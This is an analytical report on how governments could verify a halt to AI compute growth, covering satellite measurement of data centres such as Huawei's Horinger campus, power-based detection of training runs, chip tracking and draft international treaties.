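If a halt were announced when many projects were already late, some of the apparent compliance would also have happened without it, as with China's announcement in 2015, when most of its island building was nearly finished. Observers could learn more by watching what happened when the shortages eased. Permits, grid connections and equipment deliveries would show which sites could resume, and new work at those sites would be evidence that they had only been delayed.

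## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Most of the sites that Epoch AI measures are in the United States, where a permit can supply the generator count or building plan that an image leaves out. A government checking a rival's promise would rarely have such documents. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much can be learned from images without them. It is more a test of measuring a site than of finding one, because Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, had announced the campus.

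### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI published a report on the campus on 6 November 2026, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) condensed it six days later. Crews began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. All three zones now contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the cooling equipment on the roofs differs. One building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no cooling equipment that an analyst can make out. Roofs in the South and West zones carry many more units. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average data centre equipment, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate. The cooling units on the four other finished buildings implied 286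 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a current figure of only 170 MW, although the site's four buildings have a combined capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplied that capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area, which gives about 217 MW. Excluding the one building that was not yet running in August 2026 leaves 170 MW. The occupancy figure is a weak part of the estimate because the New Area holds 62 computing centres, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, and their average may be a poor guide to Huawei's AI halls. If Huawei's racks were full, the three running buildings would have about 224 MW.

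| Building | What the images and notices showed | Running by | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fans turning in June 2025; vapour over the cooling towers in March 2026 | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | Towers but no vapour in March 2026, with a crane overhead; fans turning and cars parked outside in May | May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 | Fans turning in August 2026 | August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 | Complete from outside in June 2026; local notice of completion in September | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW |

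The analysts again relied on the coloured fringes that turning fans leave in an image. The fringes are good evidence that the cooling system is on, so something inside is probably producing heat, but they don't show how much. On 5 March, vapour appeared over Building 1 but not over Building 4. The weather was presumably much the same at both, so the contrast is better evidence than the missing vapour alone would have been. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus, so its dates are the latest possible ones, and Building 4 could have reached full operation at any time between early March and 12 May.

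As at other sites, Epoch AI inferred the number of chips at Horinger from sales, assuming a lag of about four months between sale and use. That gives about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C chip and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is so wide that an outsider could not say whether Horinger was above or below a limit of, say, 100,000 H100e.

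Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so the estimate would put 11 per cent of them at Horinger. That is believable for a flagship site, but a figure twice as high might have been believable too. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its cooling estimate of 286 MW with the site's substation, at 304 MW, and its backup generators, at 230 MW. The three figures lie within about a third of one another, which supports the power estimate but doesn't test the chip estimate.

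The nearest equivalent to an American permit at Horinger was a local government announcement that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers. It has less evidence for later years. It expects 351 MW in early 2028, counting only one more building, and estimated that building's opening date from how long earlier buildings took. One report says the campus could grow to 50 buildings, which Epoch AI lists as unconfirmed.

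This gap would matter less for verifying a construction halt, which mostly requires a dated baseline. The images provide one by showing that on 18 August 2026 Building 6 was under construction and Building 3 had not been started.

### What 46 per cent measures

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent, by comparing the capacity it had located with the capacity chip makers had sold. The remaining 54 per cent includes a great deal that would be clearly visible in satellite images.

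The share found rose from 15 per cent in November 2025, as 404 Media reported, to 44 per cent by 16 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It rose because Epoch AI looked at more places, expanding its database from 13 sites to 86. With some exceptions, the database covers only sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI adds the largest first, so a chip in a data centre from 2022 counts towards the world total but not towards the share found.

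Researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement, another database or a social media post, and then turn to images. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. The researchers found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. A government with its own satellites and a reason to search whole provinces would probably find much more than 46 per cent.

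The figure could be too optimistic for sites that someone wanted to hide. Most entries in the database began with a public trace, and an undeclared site might leave none. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated earlier in 2026 that chips bought, smuggled or made in China totalled about 1.8 million H100e. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs broadly and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If those two and Horinger together hold about 300,000 H100e, they account for a sixth of the total. The rest is in smaller or older halls, in sites nobody outside has looked at, or in warehouses waiting for installation.

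### Small sites, plain buildings and unknown users

Epoch AI says that many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. They go unrecorded mainly because they attract less attention. A 50 MW data centre still has cooling equipment that shows in a sharp image. The physical limit on detection seems to be lower, at around 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to locate a threshold precisely. The paper also notes that its limit rests on this single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

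A limit near there is consistent with the fact that small sites do not need cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. A data centre with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

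Small sites are also harder to pick out because there are so many of them. The paper cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A screening method that flagged 2 per cent of innocent sites would raise about 20 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres, which inspectors could follow up, but 600 among 30,000 small ones.

Operators can also install AI chips in an existing data centre without any construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW and noted that some 500 data centres already had more than 10 MW. At the time, more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. A conversion may still be detectable if the new chips need more cooling than the old servers did. If Huawei converted the North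 zone at Horinger to dense AI servers, its sparse roofs would probably fill with equipment. A hall that already had ample cooling might not change.

Buildings without visible cooling, such as Amazon's standard design, are harder to measure than to find. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found freshly cleared land in images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled one they knew in Indiana. This works because Amazon repeats its designs, and a building of a new type would have no known example to compare it with.

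Images are least informative about who uses a site. VNET, a Chinese data centre company, runs a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. It lists the chips as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers, often on secret terms, and the user may be in another country. ChinaTalk's largest category, at about 1 million H100e (600,000 to 1.8 million), was computing that Chinese companies use over the internet in data centres abroad, which even a complete map of data centres in China would not include.

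### New chips in old halls

Newer chips allow computing capacity at Google's Omaha site to grow much faster than construction there would suggest. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of the whole campus to grow 4.5 times by the third quarter of 2028, but its IT power only 1.7 times. An observer who tracked only cooling equipment would see the smaller increase.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, replacing three-year-old chips could let a hall do about four times as much computing on the same electricity (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). Computing that needs 100 MW today would need about 10 MW in five years, which is close to the power level below which the visual signs are no longer useful for detection.

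Even the type of chip originally installed at Horinger is an assumption. Epoch AI's method works from Huawei's sales, so it would assign Huawei chips to the site whatever was inside. If the same three buildings had held the latest Nvidia chips, which according to Xataka are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, the campus would have about 200,000 H100e and look identical from above. There is no evidence of this at Horinger, and Huawei has good reason to use its own products there. But ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers have brought about 450,000 H100e into China, mostly in the past two years, so some data centres do hold smuggled chips.

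### Fifty small sites for one large one

Large training runs normally use one data centre or a few, so observers concentrate on big campuses. A 1 GW campus uses as much power as 50 sites of 20 MW. At about 1 kW per H100e, the campus could hold a million H100e and each small site 20,000. A 20 MW site is above the 10 MW at which images start to become unreliable for finding data centres, but below the 100 MW at which outsiders tend to notice them.

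Whether 50 sites could train one model together depends on how often their chips must exchange results. In ordinary training, they exchange them at every step, over very fast connections. Distributed training methods let groups of chips work separately and share updates less often. In early 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that one such method, Streaming DiLoCo, cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold and reached similar quality on models with billions of parameters. The company Prime Intellect had already used an open version of an earlier method to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

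These results suggest that slow links alone probably will not rule out distributed training. They are much weaker evidence of its cost at full scale, because the largest models are far bigger and such experiments usually join far fewer than 50 sites. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 30 per cent extra cost is hypothetical, chosen to argue that a state could afford the penalty. If it were right, matching the campus would take 65 small sites instead of 50. If the penalty doubled the cost, it would take 100. A large state could afford either, but a 30 per cent penalty would require another 300,000 H100e, almost four times what Horinger has. The inefficiency would therefore be easier to notice in chip sales than in images.

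Splitting the project also gives observers more chances to notice it. If each of 50 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of attracting suspicion, the probability that at least one did so would be 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The real probability is lower, because the sites would probably share an owner, a design and a reason for being overlooked. Noticing one site would also be weak evidence of a violation, since hundreds of ordinary data centres are as large. The site would be a violation because of its connection to the other 49, and satellite images do not record the network traffic that would show that connection.

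### Signals other than images

Electricity use can indicate what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power drawn by the whole building rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips answering users' requests do not produce this steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and needed only two power readings a second.

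They also tried eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Only one defeated the detector, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well.

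All of the power recordings were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other loads with a regular cycle would set off the detector. The detector has not yet been tested on a real building with thousands of chips. The larger limitation for finding undeclared sites is that somebody has to install the meter, so the method works only where the site is already known and its owner or government allows access.

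Utility bills and grid data could reveal undeclared sites, but only if the utility cooperates, and a rival state's utility would have little reason to. They are also less useful for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart compare the 6 MW drawn by a 5,000-chip cluster with the use of about 5,500 American homes, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that millions of ordinary customers draw 0.1 MW. These arguments are persuasive for small sites, although neither paper tests them on actual grid data.

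Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than buildings, because hidden clusters may be undetectable, most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. Sales records have been tested more than most other signals. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of the world's AI chips to an owner (15.7 million of 20.2 million), when its database of sites had located only 15 per cent. Ownership is also concentrated, with the five largest cloud companies holding 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

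The paper uses the untraced remainder, perhaps a million chips, as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The cluster could be larger, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A company or state could buy chips openly and still not disclose where it had put them.

ChinaTalk's estimate shows how useful records can be even in a country where many purchases are illegal. It put the total available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on the computing needed to train and run Chinese models, came to almost the same figure, and the two authors compared notes only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck because both ranges were wide. News of just one alleged plot, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, raised the smuggling estimate for 2025 from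 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Thermal images are most useful for checking whether a known building is running. The thermal drone survey at Vineland found a hall cold months after its reported start. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) describes the opposite case, a 100 MW hall in Oklahoma that industry records listed as under construction, with a start date of 31 July. SynMax's satellite monitoring had not settled whether the hall was running, but a drone flight on 15 July found that it was. The two flights are real tests, though SynMax sells the service and chose which cases to publish, and both took place in airspace open to its drones. The evidence from satellites is thinner. SatVu (2025) published its 3.5 m thermal image of the Bitcoin mine at Rockdale as a demonstration, and the mine's location was already known.

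Information from suppliers might reveal a site before it gives off any heat to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so manufacturers' public statements and private records could expose a hidden one. It proposes using these, along with infrared images and news reports, to choose places for inspectors to visit. The idea is sensible and resembles how nuclear inspectors follow up procurement records, but it remains a proposal.

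In at least one case, insiders have provided information that satellites could not. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was planning a data centre of about 1 GW at Ulanqab and preparing a large order of Huawei chips for it. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the reporting relied on people familiar with the project, which might begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Satellite images could not have shown the chip order or identified DeepSeek as the company behind a cleared site.

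Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective because they have strong precedents in other fields. The DeepSeek leak is weaker support than it looks, since its sources were describing a commercial project, not reporting a broken promise. A secret site of a few megawatts would also have few employees who could report it, just as it would have few cooling towers to spot.

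## Proposed agreements to halt AI compute growth

No international agreement to freeze AI computing was in force at the start of December 2026. Researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could verify compliance with one, but small hidden sites are the hardest problem for most of their schemes.

In 2026 people in the AI industry began asking for a slower pace, though not for a halt to building. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait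 of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a company could follow all these rules while building data centres at full speed. President Trump has sent mixed signals. Earlier in the month in which he met President Xi, Reuters reported him saying that he did not mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, the day of their meeting in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Neither remark commits the United States to a pause or to verifying one.

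### What the 2025 draft would stop

The fullest proposal is an unsigned draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at every mental task, until it can be built safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

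The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low to leave a margin for algorithms that get more out of each operation. They would also restrict research into such algorithms and into more efficient chips.

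The agreement would allow construction to continue, factories to keep making AI chips, and owners to keep running existing models on them under supervision. The clause closest to a halt in compute growth lets the agreement's executive council cap each year's chip production, leaving room for replacements and modest expansion. A new data centre would therefore break the agreement only if its owner or government had not declared it, so observers would compare their images with a register of declared data centres rather than with a baseline of unfinished buildings.

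### Declaring and gathering the chips

The threshold for the duty to declare is very low. The duty covers any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, if the chips are in one place or linked closely enough to work together. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold by accident.

The 16-chip figure follows from the training limits. One H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 16 running at half speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations, where a run needs approval, in 7.3 days, and 10²⁴, where runs are banned, in two years. Someone with undeclared chips could still do a run that needs approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

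Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. It would give the agreement's technical body a register of the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so that nobody could write them off and repair them later. Large data centres would stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

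### The part given to satellites, aircraft and electricity data

The table gives the draft's own estimates for clusters of different sizes. The last two columns rate the methods for checking another country.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to finish a banned run | Registered by | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
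| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | No use |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use | No use |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | No use |

Scher and colleagues based the ratings on judgement rather than tests, but the ratings fit the evidence that images become unreliable below about 10,000 H100e. Aircraft would also help to watch the big data centres on the first day in case anyone tried to remove chips. Electricity data would help to identify sites with unexplained high power use. Inspectors might then have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. Governments would probably share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

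Most of the deadlines fall just before a cluster of the relevant size could finish a banned run, so the schedule follows a version of the "in time to respond" standard for detection. The schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which allows only 120 days for every cluster, whereas the appendix does not expect to register the smallest until the second year. The deadline for the largest sites is also too late, because 100,000 H100e could finish a banned run in under three hours. A satellite can show that such a site exists, but only inspectors or instruments inside it could detect the run in time.

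Leaving the chips in place therefore gives other countries less warning if a government withdraws from the agreement. That government could start training almost at once, whereas if everyone had destroyed their chips and chip factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep benefiting from existing AI.

The draft takes its rules on observation from the 1972 ABM Treaty. Parties may not interfere with one another's national technical means or use deliberate concealment measures that impede them. The draft omits the 1972 exemption for current construction practices, which had let the Soviet Union defend covers it had always used. This closes a loophole but could lead to new disputes, since builders of data centres have ordinary reasons to cover their work, as the American crews did at the Minuteman silos.

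If an image raised suspicion, a government could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. By comparison, the United States took more than half a year to get into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. But the draft allows a challenge inspection only if the whole executive council agrees, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, but the draft's article on inspections has no such rule.

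The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That may be enough for large sites but not for small ones. With a 2 per cent error rate, a search of the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW would produce about 200 to 600 false alarms. If a fifth of those alarms were in one country, inspectors would need two to six years to clear them.

### Limits a thousand times apart

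*How to Catch a GPU* compares the draft with seven other proposals. Six of the eight mention satellite surveillance, five mention aircraft and five mention power monitoring. The comparison records only whether a proposal mentions a method, not how much the proposal relies on it.

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits: the draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the "Compute Pause Button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). Some limits apply to the total operations in a training run, and others to the speed of a cluster. The table converts speeds to H100e at the draft's rate of 989 trillion operations a second per H100.

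| Proposal | Banned training run | Run needing a licence or monitoring | Banned cluster | Cluster needing a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 10,000 H100e | About 100 H100e |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100,000 H100e | About 1,000 H100e |

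Satellites would be most useful for verifying Aguirre's cap on clusters, but his is one of the two proposals that do not include them. Even for his cap, finding a site would be easier than measuring it, as the wide range in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger showed. Miotti's cap is about as small as satellites can reliably find, and every cluster size in the last column is too small for them. Either cap would also go beyond a freeze and require owners to remove chips they already use, since one building at Google's site in Omaha added 111,000 H100e when it opened in 2026.

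Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controls on both chips and the chip market. Chips would have built-in limits on how many operations they could do, or would need a licence that a regulator had to renew. Governments would keep a registry of chips, control exports and limit production. If this system works, it needs no satellites, but it can act only on chips that carry the controls.

### Satellites as a supplement

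An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), gave satellites a larger role. It considered limits on the size, number and location of data centres as well as on training, so it comes closer to addressing a construction halt than most later work. It sorted ten methods by how much consent each requires. A state could use remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the other side's agreement. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers would need the host's permission. Chips that report their own location or use would need rules that bind the manufacturers.

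Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because the heat from computing equipment is difficult to mask, though researchers have so far used such images mostly on data centres whose locations were already known. Wasil and colleagues also recognised that a state could put a data centre underground or divide the computing among several smaller sites, and they argued for combining methods so that each would make up for the weaknesses of the others.

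In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms and estimated how soon governments could use them. They rated both ordinary and infrared satellite images "High", with a lead time of under a year. Chips that prove their location by answering timed signals were also rated "High" but would take two to four years. A tamper-proof device attached to each chip to enforce the rules was rated "Medium" and would take two to five years.

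These ratings describe technical readiness, not the chance of catching a violator. "High" means that there is no major technical obstacle. The ratings also assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, but say that a search may work if a rule covers only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips.

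*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published by the research organisation RAND in July 2025, went further. One of its five authors is Lennart Heim, who had doubted the value of satellite images for tracking computing power in 2024. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each designed to detect violations without help from the others:

1. security features inside the chips, which record what they do;
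2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things such as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence, including agents and intercepted communications.

The paper lists satellite images among 15 supplements, not among its layers, and considers the supplements too limited in scope or too easy to get round. Satellite images are most useful for picking out suspect sites for inspectors to enter. They can also make cheating harder indirectly. A state that built a data centre under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

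In the short term, the six layers are weaker than satellites. The first three depend on unsolved technical problems, and the strictest version of the third could require millions of sensors, one for every chip. The other three could start soon because they rely on people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. That number could fall as AI does more of the work, but people would still have to build and maintain the data centre. Two governments that wanted to check a halt next year would have few of the technical instruments, but they would have informants, interviews, intelligence and images.

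### What happens as the threshold shrinks

*How to Catch a GPU* divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. It examines how well each would work if a dangerous model needed less and less computing. Inspectors would monitor declared chips individually and could cut off a site's power as a last resort, so they could enforce a lower limit, though at greater expense. New chips would still come from a handful of factories. A secret chip factory might eventually become feasible, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

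The paper concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because smaller halls are harder to pick out. It cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state is trying to hide them.

The three tasks also affect one another. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden stock could not grow, so they would need to search for it thoroughly only once, when the agreement began. The hidden chips would also typically wear out within a few years.

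A falling threshold is a realistic concern. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100). Its makers could then train it in a week on 16 H100s, without declaring the chips or asking for approval. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven by itself. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, before AI systems did as much of the research as they do now, so the current rate may well be higher.

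Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than before. The rule would then keep up with improvements in algorithms, but each reduction would extend it to smaller clusters, which are harder to find by satellite.

### What a halt should cover

The argument for halting construction only at large sites is that outsiders can already check compliance. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate the big data centres within days or weeks, and researchers have already used commercial images to measure dozens of them. These checks require neither the host's consent nor new technology. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was limited in a similar way, leaving out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

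The same treaty also illustrates the main objection to a halt on large sites. Testing continued underground, and a halt would similarly push computing into smaller sites, while owners could install better chips in existing halls. Supporters can answer that both routes are slower and more expensive than building a new campus. That is enough if the aim is to slow the growth of computing, but not if even one secret project is intolerable, as Scher and colleagues believe.

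People who hold that stricter aim tend to think a halt would fail without inspections and chip tracking. Their best evidence is how concentrated the supply chain is. One company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and most of the processors come from a few plants in Taiwan. Counting chips there is easier than looking for them later among tens of thousands of buildings. Tracking would also catch a project spread over many small sites, which satellites might miss.

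The weakness of this position is the existing stock of chips. The draft estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and no factory record would show where they are now. China's own chip industry is also growing, so its government would have to let foreigners into its factories and open its records, which governments rarely accept at the start. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites alone, and Soviet and American inspectors gained broad access to each other's missile sites only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A state could also falsify its own register, and satellite images are one of the few checks that do not depend on the state's cooperation. Satellites and chip tracking are therefore more useful together than the argument between their supporters suggests.

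The objection from algorithms is more fundamental, because it applies even if outsiders can verify a halt perfectly. If a company can get three times as much from the same chips each year, a halt to construction would slow growth in effective computing but not stop it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. If that trend and the algorithmic one both continued, the combined increase over three years would be about 2,500 times (4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year, cubed). If all growth in computing stopped, better algorithms alone would give an increase of 27 times. If only construction stopped and owners kept replacing their chips, with computing per watt improving at the usual rate of about 1.6 times a year, the increase would be about 110 times.

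A construction halt would therefore prevent most of the growth but still allow a substantial amount. This estimate is rough, partly because a company could devote a larger share of its existing chips to one training run. Still, it shows that a halt would be useful but could not provide permanent protection.

Another reply, from Scher and Thiergart, is that whoever has the most computing power usually also gains the most from a new algorithm, so an agreement covering only the most capable models could keep focusing on the largest owners. A cap on hardware also limits how many copies of a finished model anyone can run, which a limit on training does not. The number of copies matters more now than in 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft and did not think it obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. Amodei, who proposes a wait before one model helps build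 the next, assumes that strong models will soon do much to advance it, if they do not already.

The draft's solution is to restrict research. Governments would control or prohibit work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites and better chips. They would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

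They admit that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. As one check, inspectors would review the training runs that the agreement still allowed and permit only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in a submitted run would be evidence of forbidden research. This would catch a laboratory that used its discovery openly, but not one that used it on 16 chips of its own.
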